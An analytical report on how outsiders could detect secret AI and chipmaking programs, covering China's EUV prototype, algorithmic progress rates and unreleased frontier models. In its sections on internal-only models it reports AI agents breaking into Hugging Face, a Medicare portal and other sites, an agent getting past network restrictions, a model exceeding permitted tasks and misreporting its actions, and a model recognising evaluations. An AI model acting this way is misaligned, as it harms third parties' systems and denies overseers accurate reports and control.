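China hid the scarce specialists working on a secret chipmaking project for years, but the project still became public. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Previously, only the Dutch company ASML had mastered the technology. Its EUV machines cost about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

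The laboratory relied on former ASML engineers. In 2019, China began an aggressive campaign to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help with buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were especially attractive recruits because they knew the technology and fewer professional ties restrained them. About 100 recent graduates took apart components and reassembled them to learn how they worked, while a camera filmed each desk.

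One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by their false names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Huawei, which helps to coordinate the wider effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Staff on its semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week. Intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer of parts.

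The laboratory finished the prototype in early 2025, and it stayed secret until Reuters reported it that December. The recruitment campaign had begun about six years earlier. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

Insiders exposed the project. Two people with knowledge of it described the prototype, and others supplied or confirmed further details, including the false identity cards. They spoke anonymously, and nobody has publicly explained why they talked. Chinese authorities did not respond to the report.

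Outsiders could have seen parts of the effort earlier. Two Chinese employees still at ASML said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. In March 2025, an institute that worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, so the work of at least one important specialist was still publicly visible. Online auctions in China also offered older ASML equipment. These signs were consistent with China's public goal of making its own chips, but none of them showed that a machine was working in Shenzhen.

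The case is hard to compare with the leak model because nobody outside knows how many of the thousands of engineers in the wider effort had heard about the prototype. If 1,000 had, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak in the first year would be 63%. Foreign intelligence services may also have known about the prototype before the press did, in which case the secret leaked earlier than the public record suggests.

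The report changed what outsiders knew about China's progress, but less than the word "prototype" might suggest. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that some experts still doubt China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade.

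Jo reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, has announced its own EUV light source and promises to commercialise it in three to five years. The light source's reported performance is far below what chip factories need. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Publicity can also attract funding. Outsiders therefore have to allow for exaggeration as well as secrecy, and even a real prototype can be many years from use in a factory. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with its EUV machines came out in 2019.

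## Algorithms and training methods

Unlike an EUV machine, a new training method can go into use within months. It needs no new equipment, so it is the easiest part of an AI program to hide from satellites and inspectors. It is harder to hide from rivals, who hire the same people and often work on the same ideas.

### What a better method looks like

A researcher can often describe a new method in a page or two, or write it as a few hundred lines of code. The main idea of a "mixture-of-experts" model, for example, fits in one sentence: each piece of text passes through only some of the weights, which saves computing. Using this method doesn't change the building, the power supply or the number of chips.

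Early tests need little hardware either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared old and new model designs in experiments of up to 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 running at a third of its peak speed would finish the largest experiment in under an hour.

Small tests can mislead, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods became important only on large models and would have looked useless on small ones. A secret team therefore eventually has to try its methods in a big training run. From outside, that run looks like any other in the same data center.

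### Ideas, know-how and weights

The idea behind a method is hard to keep secret because everyone who works on the method has to understand it, and a leak to a rival can't be undone.

Making a new training method work at scale takes know-how, such as which data to mix and what to do when a run goes wrong. Much of this know-how is unwritten and spread across a team, so a rival who hires one member or steals one document gets only part of it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) compares this with EUV lithography, where a thief with the designs would still lack decades of experience in keeping the machines running. He warns that this protection is weakening, because companies are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI systems can use it.

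Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can easily copy them, even if the file is terabytes in size, but few people need that access. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require reading a frontier model's full weights. A developer can therefore restrict access to the weights in a way that it cannot restrict knowledge of an idea. A thief who got the weights could run the model at once, but would still have to work out how to train its successor.

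A developer can also publish some of its methods and keep the rest secret. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and described many of its techniques, but withheld plenty of details, according to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. Suppose that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year:

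Compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model that once took 27,000 H100e would then take 1,000 for a training run of the same length. Researchers sometimes multiply a developer's physical compute by its efficiency gain to get its "effective compute". Satellites and chip records help an outsider estimate the physical compute, but not the efficiency gain.

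The figure of three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, in models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula for how prediction improves as models and datasets grow, then used it to estimate how much smaller a later model and its dataset could be for the same result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still draws on their estimate, citing a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year.

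*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it estimates how much capability rises with compute alone. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models for this because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe.

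Yearly gain = exp(rise in capability per year from better methods ÷ rise in capability per unit of log compute)

= exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is uncertain. Using only Llama 2 would have given a result of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 would have given 20. Across the three generations, the uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper identified which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each capability level with the least compute, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The author expected a 20-fold drop the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

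A critic in the comments on the full post argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author removed them and still got 16 and 44, and the critic conceded. Other objections are harder to answer. The rates for individual capability levels range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which casts doubt on any average of them, and developers may have tuned newer models more heavily for the tests.

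These estimates measure different things. The lowest leaves out post-training, the later stages in which models learn skills such as reasoning. The highest includes post-training and the benefits of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. These figures don't include the compute used to train the original model.

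MIRI's rates are therefore more relevant to a secret program trying to match a model that someone else has already built. The lower rates seem a better guide for a program trying to get ahead of everyone, because it would have no stronger model to learn from and no proof that its goal was reachable. Distillation can also expose a program, because the program has to query the stronger model many times. Chan (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all documented distillation campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide their origin.

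### How small a program outsiders would have to find

Repeating Grok 4's training in three months would take about 100,000 H100e running at a third of peak speed, and a site that size is hard to hide. The table shows how much capacity it would take to reach the same capability later, and when that requirement would drop below 10,000 H100e, roughly where Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection.

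| Yearly efficiency gain | H100e after one year | After two years | After three years | Below 10,000 H100e after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 | 24 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 | 7 months |

The highest rates can't continue for long, because within three years they would make it possible to train Grok 4 on half a chip. But the first year matters most for warning, and the estimates for that year differ by a factor of 20. If training became three times more efficient each year, a government would have about two years before a developer could train a model equivalent to Grok 4 at a site the government might miss. At 60 times a year, it would have seven months. More efficient chips would further reduce the power needed.

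Scher and Thiergart conclude that a monitoring scheme aimed at a fixed capability must either start with very broad coverage or keep broadening it. A scheme aimed at frontier programs has better prospects, because frontier training needs more compute every year.

Small programs may also gain less from new methods than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If this is right, much of the progress in algorithms is available only to those with many chips. But the last figure is extrapolated far beyond anything they tested, and it excludes gains from better training data, which may account for much of the improvement.

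A secret training method can also lead outsiders to underestimate what a site can do. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a program is a year ahead of published methods, it can do with 33,000 H100e what outsiders believe takes 100,000. Even if they knew of every site, they could dismiss the right one as too small.

### OpenAI's reasoning method

The method behind "reasoning" models shows how long an important idea can stay inside one company. A reasoning model writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Even this short description would have been valuable to OpenAI's rivals in 2023.

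OpenAI had a project called Q* by November 2023 at the latest, and released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In between, outsiders knew the project's name and speculated about what it was. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck counts this as ten months of secrecy. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method.

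The release of o1 showed competitors that the approach worked, so they knew where to focus their effort. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a paper on how reasoning could emerge from this kind of training. The approach had gone from a private project to a published method in roughly 14 months.

### Was DeepSeek hidden or ignored?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that nearly a week passed before it "exploded in Western media". Within two weeks of the release, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app on Apple's US store, according to Fortune (2025), and markets were in turmoil. People were alarmed that R1 came close to o1's performance at a claimed cost far below what American companies were spending.

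Very little of this had been secret. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a large Chinese hedge fund, and started with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. It had released a programming model in November 2023 and a general model, V2, in May 2024, according to S&P Global. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to a Chinese technology site that July. The claim that training had cost less than $6 million came from a technical report that DeepSeek had published in December on an earlier model, V3.

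Even R1 had a preview before its full release. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a profile published with a translation of Liang's interview, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and said that R1 had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a post on a minor blog, discussed that profile on 31 December 2024, three weeks before that release.

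The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* notes that some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024. Senior officials from two administrations still said DeepSeek surprised them. Intelligence agencies may have issued warnings that remain classified, but any such warnings seem to have made little impression.

DeepSeek's R1 surprised American technologists and investors mainly because they had not been paying attention. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls the company "an open secret to many" and partly blames a belief that America's lead was insurmountable. Even the analyst behind Stratechery, who had written about R1 and its low cost within days of its release, later admitted that he had failed to foresee how much it would change the debate about the US and China.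 He compares the reaction to the uproar in 2023 over a Huawei phone, whose advanced Chinese-made chip did not surprise people who had been following the manufacturer.

The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes that three other Chinese laboratories announced models at about the same time as DeepSeek and also claimed to match o1. An analyst in 2024 would have had to single out DeepSeek from several companies making similar claims.

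The case offers little reassurance about secret programs, because DeepSeek wanted people to read its papers and use its models. If it had stopped publishing after V2 and kept R1 to itself, outsiders would have known only about a rich hedge fund, a stock of old chips and some promising earlier work. In fact they had much more evidence than that and still failed to draw the right conclusion.

### How secret methods get out

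People carry methods with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly to return to OpenAI and work on AI that improves AI. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Information also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Buck says he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another.

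Staff moves explain only part of how methods spread. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five open papers had never left China to study or work. A state could also stop its scientists from resigning or travelling, which would almost completely prevent methods from spreading this way.

Spies can get information that no employee would take to a new job, as the Soviet Union's spies did with the atomic bomb. Lohn thinks that China's motives for stealing AI technology were limited until recently but are growing as models become useful for hacking. He mentions Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released when he testified. China could not test the model and would have to use theft to find out what it could do, so secrecy can make a program a more attractive target.

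Rivals also discover the same things independently. In 2022, Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. The three Chinese announcements of early 2025 may be another example. CSIS suspects that the Chinese government coordinated them, but arranging the timing would have been easier than supplying three companies with working models. The performance claims came from the companies themselves.

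Competitors can learn more about a model once it is on sale. DeepSeek's low prices had already started a price war in China before R1 made it famous. A low price may mean the seller has an efficient method, or only that it is willing to lose money, and the model's speed can help show which. A long pause before each answer suggests the model is doing a lot of computation first. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have extracted parts of one of OpenAI's models by sending it queries. None of this is possible with a model that stays inside the company. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes one such model, with gold-medal mathematics skills, which OpenAI held back in 2025.

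### Do the secrets last?

Buck estimates that working inside a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a guess, though he says it is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked. Buck also talks to those staff all the time, so a foreign intelligence analyst would presumably be further behind. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones, and Chan says several months or more.

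The gap can look even smaller. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and many people called it a cheaper equivalent. A week is too short to copy a method and train a model with it, so Z.ai must have been working on similar lines already. Some ideas do spread openly. For example, Chan notes that Z.ai and others have adopted a technique DeepSeek invented to reduce computing and memory use.

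Similar test scores don't prove that two developers use equally good methods. Buck acknowledges that open-weight models have probably relied on a lot of distillation, so their makers may be further behind in methods than their test results suggest. Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain China's progress, since its laboratories also publish original work that American researchers respect. Distillation and original research may both contribute, but it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much.

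The best attempt to measure lasting secrets is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured how much of the difference in performance remained after accounting for compute and release date. Some companies consistently got more from their compute, up to 61 times as much as small developers. Mertens et al. conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

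The figure of 61 is less impressive than it sounds. Microsoft and Nvidia had the clearest advantages, and the study's evidence for them comes mostly from smaller models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the study could not statistically distinguish the advantage from zero, partly because it relied on outside guesses of how much compute they used. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. This suggests that secret programs need large sites, which would reassure anyone looking for them, but the study left out reasoning models and so missed the most valuable secret of the period.

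Companies are trying to keep more to themselves. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier developers had cut back on the research they publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this kind of secrecy could make smaller developers catch up much more slowly, though they would still catch up eventually if any progress was shared. Buck expects outsiders to fall further behind if one company's AI systems start to speed up its research, because a company with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to release anything.

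A major idea probably stays exclusive for months, or at most a year or two, once several well-funded competitors are looking for it. Know-how probably stays exclusive longer, but even its owners don't fully control it. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of about 40.

A secret program would have an advantage over these companies because it could read everything its rivals published and hire their former employees, while publishing nothing and selling no products. Rivals might still discover its best method for themselves, but they would have no reason to suspect that the program had found it first.

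## Internal-only models and unpublished training results

To find out whether a training method works, a developer has to train a model with it, and the developer can keep that model secret too. An internal-only model is one that its developer tests or uses but has not released. AI companies disclosed several of these in 2026, often with dates, so outsiders can estimate how far behind the public was.

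### From training to release

During a training run, developers save copies of the model's weights, called snapshots, and staff can test or use any of them while the run continues, so there is no single day on which a model is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the behaviour of early snapshots as well as the final one, and reports tests on a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually comes out on the day of release.

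Before a release, staff test whether the model could help someone hack a network or make a weapon, and whether it follows instructions. The developer may also give access to outside testers, including government bodies. Employees start using the model for their own work, which can reveal faults that the tests missed. If the faults are serious, the developer trains the model further and repeats much of the testing. Managers then decide whether to offer it to everyone, to a few customers or to nobody.

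Outsiders cannot directly see internal-only models or unpublished training results. Testing is inference, so it runs on existing chips, and the results are stored as files. An internal-only model has no price and no customers to report problems. Outside testers know more than the public, but they are few and the developer chooses them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's latest risk report, apparently published the same day, discussed no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were.

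Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. According to the card, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not put on general sale.

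The public now had well over 200 pages about a model it could not try. Three weeks later, Lohn told the congressional commission that Anthropic had not released its full list of software flaws, because the number of flaws had overwhelmed the company. Outside testers and partners could check some of the claims, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Even a general release can hide part of a model's ability. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology in the Mythos version. A member of the public who sees Fable 5.2 refuse a hacking task therefore learns about its safeguards but very little about what the underlying model can do.

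### OpenAI's mathematics model

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a fluid obeying them could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

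OpenAI's newest product at the time was GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. The company had begun training a stronger model on 28 August. When the first customers tried Astra, that model had been in training for six days and had been working on the mathematics for two.

The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a list that includes Navier–Stokes. They set large groups of AI agents to work on the open problems. Each agent was a copy of the model that used tools and exchanged messages with other copies. About 88 hours after the first agents started, one group had the proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

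The rumour was partly wrong. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. That problem is not on the Millennium list. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them on or after 6 September to suggest a joint announcement. Until then, OpenAI knew that something had happened but not what, although it is about as well placed to hear gossip as any organisation in the field. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed.

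Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that later in September OpenAI claimed the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October, with the model still unreleased, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results.

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the failures. When OpenAI published ten results from a pre-release version of Astra in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had failed to solve. The October release was better in this respect, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. That suggests a success rate of about 9%, though a group of results may cover more than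 one problem.

Proofs are unusually good evidence of a model's ability because outsiders can check them without access to the model. Very few abilities produce evidence like this. A proof also doesn't show whether the same model can run a company's accounts or break into its network, and in this case outsiders would have had no proof to check if OpenAI had chosen to say nothing.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

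OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which summarises the interview, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

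By another measure, the training had worked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Whether that makes it a success depends on how much a developer cares about control, and a secret program in a hurry might have used it anyway.

Outsiders had little reason to expect the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the previous version, reports a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI rejected Astra's successor for much the same kind of behaviour. Without Jain's interview, the public would have noticed only that October passed without a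 launch, which could have had many explanations.

OpenAI kept the base model, the product of pre-training, for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI calling this its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

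### How long is the gap?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in the group's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before its public announcement. He calls this a guess and gives no data for it. He also kept the essay in draft for a year, so the figure may describe an earlier period.

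Other insiders have said similar things. Willison quotes a July 2025 post, apparently by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, saying that people at frontier laboratories usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". The table compares the guess with dates mostly from the developers.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | Announced | Gap | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 contest | 19 July 2025 | Days | No plans for several months |
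| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days | To partners only, 7 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | No date | 1 August 2026 | Unknown | From 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 11 days | Not by 6 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No date | 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Never |

Astra's announcement date is the date of OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the August results that Willison commented on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, this was the first official confirmation of the name.

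Every measurable gap is shorter than three months, which is weak evidence against the guess. The first dates are late, because a snapshot of Mythos Preview with most of the final model's ability may have existed well before 24 February. The table can also include only announced models, so it would miss a capability that a company withheld for a year and never mentioned. The same bias affected Grimes's estimates of leaks.

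OpenAI is also especially keen to publicise mathematical results. It shared results from unreleased models in July 2025 and in February, May, August and September 2026. A company has less reason to publicise an ability that frightens people or helps competitors. The reasoning method behind o1 stayed private for at least ten months, slightly longer than Kokotajlo's range.

For abilities that the big American companies want to advertise in 2026, a few weeks to a few months seems a better estimate of the delay than Kokotajlo's range, which may still be right for other abilities. The public waits longer for a product than for an announcement. Kokotajlo expects the delay to grow if a model becomes able to automate its developer's research.

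### Models that expose themselves

Developers do not fully control when the public finds out about an internal model. If the model can reach the internet, it may affect somebody else's computers, and the owner may notice and say so.

This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until four days later, on 20 July, that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been putting through a cybersecurity test.

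The other case took much longer to become public. In June, an experimental OpenAI model accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but this was not disclosed until September. Engadget reports that by the end of that month, OpenAI had also admitted to incidents involving two US government websites, a German programming forum and a service that distributes software packages.

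Hugging Face detected the break-in, which is the first of the three steps towards warning. OpenAI provided the attribution. If the agents had belonged to a secret state program, the state could have kept quiet, and investigators would probably have looked for human hackers. Even a correct attribution would have left a lot to interpret, since one break-in shows only that a model can break into one place.

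Accidents like these are still valuable to outsiders because the evidence sits on the victim's computers, where the developer can't delete it. A secret program could reduce the risk by keeping its models off the internet, but that would make them less useful and harder to test realistically. Isolation could also fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face.

### Why capability is harder to infer than a cluster

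An outsider who has found a cluster can estimate its H100e to within a factor of two or so by counting its cooling fans. There is no similar way to estimate how capable a model trained there is, because the same chips running for the same time can produce very different results depending on the methods and data.

Sometimes a company's staff don't expect a result either. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that a small team developed the model separately from GPT-5, the company's next product. The result surprised many OpenAI researchers, and an analyst could not have predicted it even with perfect satellite pictures of every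 OpenAI site.

A model's ability also depends on how much computing its owner spends on running it. Nearly all the results in OpenAI's October release came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes group had around 10,000 agents working at once. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. Spread over 88 hours, the rate was:

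130 billion tokens ÷ (88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 410,000 tokens per second

That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent. If, for illustration, one H100e could produce 100 tokens a second with this model, the whole group would have needed about 4,100 H100e, or 1.5% of the capacity of Colossus 1. At Abilene's efficiency, those chips would use 3.3 MW, which nobody watching a site of several hundred megawatts would notice. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or speed. But the estimate would have to be far too low for the work to be noticeable from outside.

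Test results can stay private even if the tests are public. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, and published the model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). A secret program could download the same problems, have its own mathematicians mark the answers and keep the results secret.

The developer may also misread its own tests. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently during tests, so a spy who stole them might reach the same wrong conclusion as the developer.

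A failed training run is no easier to recognise. A run that produces a useless model uses the same chips and nearly as much electricity as one that produces a breakthrough. Power use may drop if the developer gives up early, but it also drops when a run finishes, and it may not drop at all if the operator gives the chips other work. In September, OpenAI stopped one training run and temporarily halted similar work after an agent got past its network restrictions. If someone measuring the site's power had seen it fall, they could have concluded that the model was complete, that it had failed, or that an electrical transformer needed repair.

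### What compute totals still predict

Compute does limit what a program can train from scratch. The calculation needs only the size of the cluster, the time available and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice:

Training operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed × seconds

A program that ran 100,000 H100-equivalent chips at a third of peak speed for six months could perform about 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as Grok 4's training took in 2025. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year and the program's are a year ahead of everyone else's, that might be equivalent to six to twelve times Grok 4's training. These are upper limits, because the program might use half its chips for inference, or the run might fail entirely.

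The ceiling is more informative when it is low. With 5,000 H100e, the same six months would give about a tenth of Grok 4's training operations, or the equivalent of 30–60% with the year's lead. An outsider who was sure of the chip count could be fairly confident that the program had not trained a better model than Grok 4 on its own in that time. The program could still have a better model if it had stolen the weights of somebody else's model or trained on its outputs.

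The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that, over a year or more, compute is also a reasonable guide to which developers will be near the front. It is much worse at predicting sudden jumps. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than its previous trend, and attributes the extra gain to something other than AI speeding up its research. Extending the trend would have given too low a forecast, even with an accurate count of Anthropic's chips.

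Compute totals are more useful for estimating how widely a program could use a model whose abilities are already known. If each H100e produced 100 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, Colossus 1 could run about 670,000 agents like those that worked on Navier–Stokes. That number of agents would matter a great deal in hacking or AI research, where many copies can divide the work. A government could also use a rival's compute total to put a rough limit on what the rival could do with a stolen model.

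Outsiders can estimate the internal models of a company that sells AI by combining the compute estimate with its latest release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, so anyone could test those models and then allow for a few months of unseen progress. Outsiders would have no model to start from if a state program had never released anything. They could estimate how much training it could do, but they would have to guess how good its methods were and whether any of its runs had worked.

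## Programs spread over many sites or run inside ordinary data centers

Estimating how much training a state could do depends on knowing which sites belong to its program. The state could make those sites harder to identify by dividing the work among many small ones or doing it inside a publicly known data center. Both arrangements weaken every physical sign of a secret program, but the program still needs just as many chips.

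### Why the chips usually sit together

In a conventional training run, each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of a batch of text, and the chips combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that they do this several times a second.

The chips exchange roughly one number for every weight in the model, so slow connections are hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long one exchange would take for DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion weights, over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second:

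2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training V3 took about 235,000 of these exchanges, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

### Training at a distance

Developers training a model across distant sites can build faster connections between the sites or exchange less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models together over the internet. A state could use methods from both groups.

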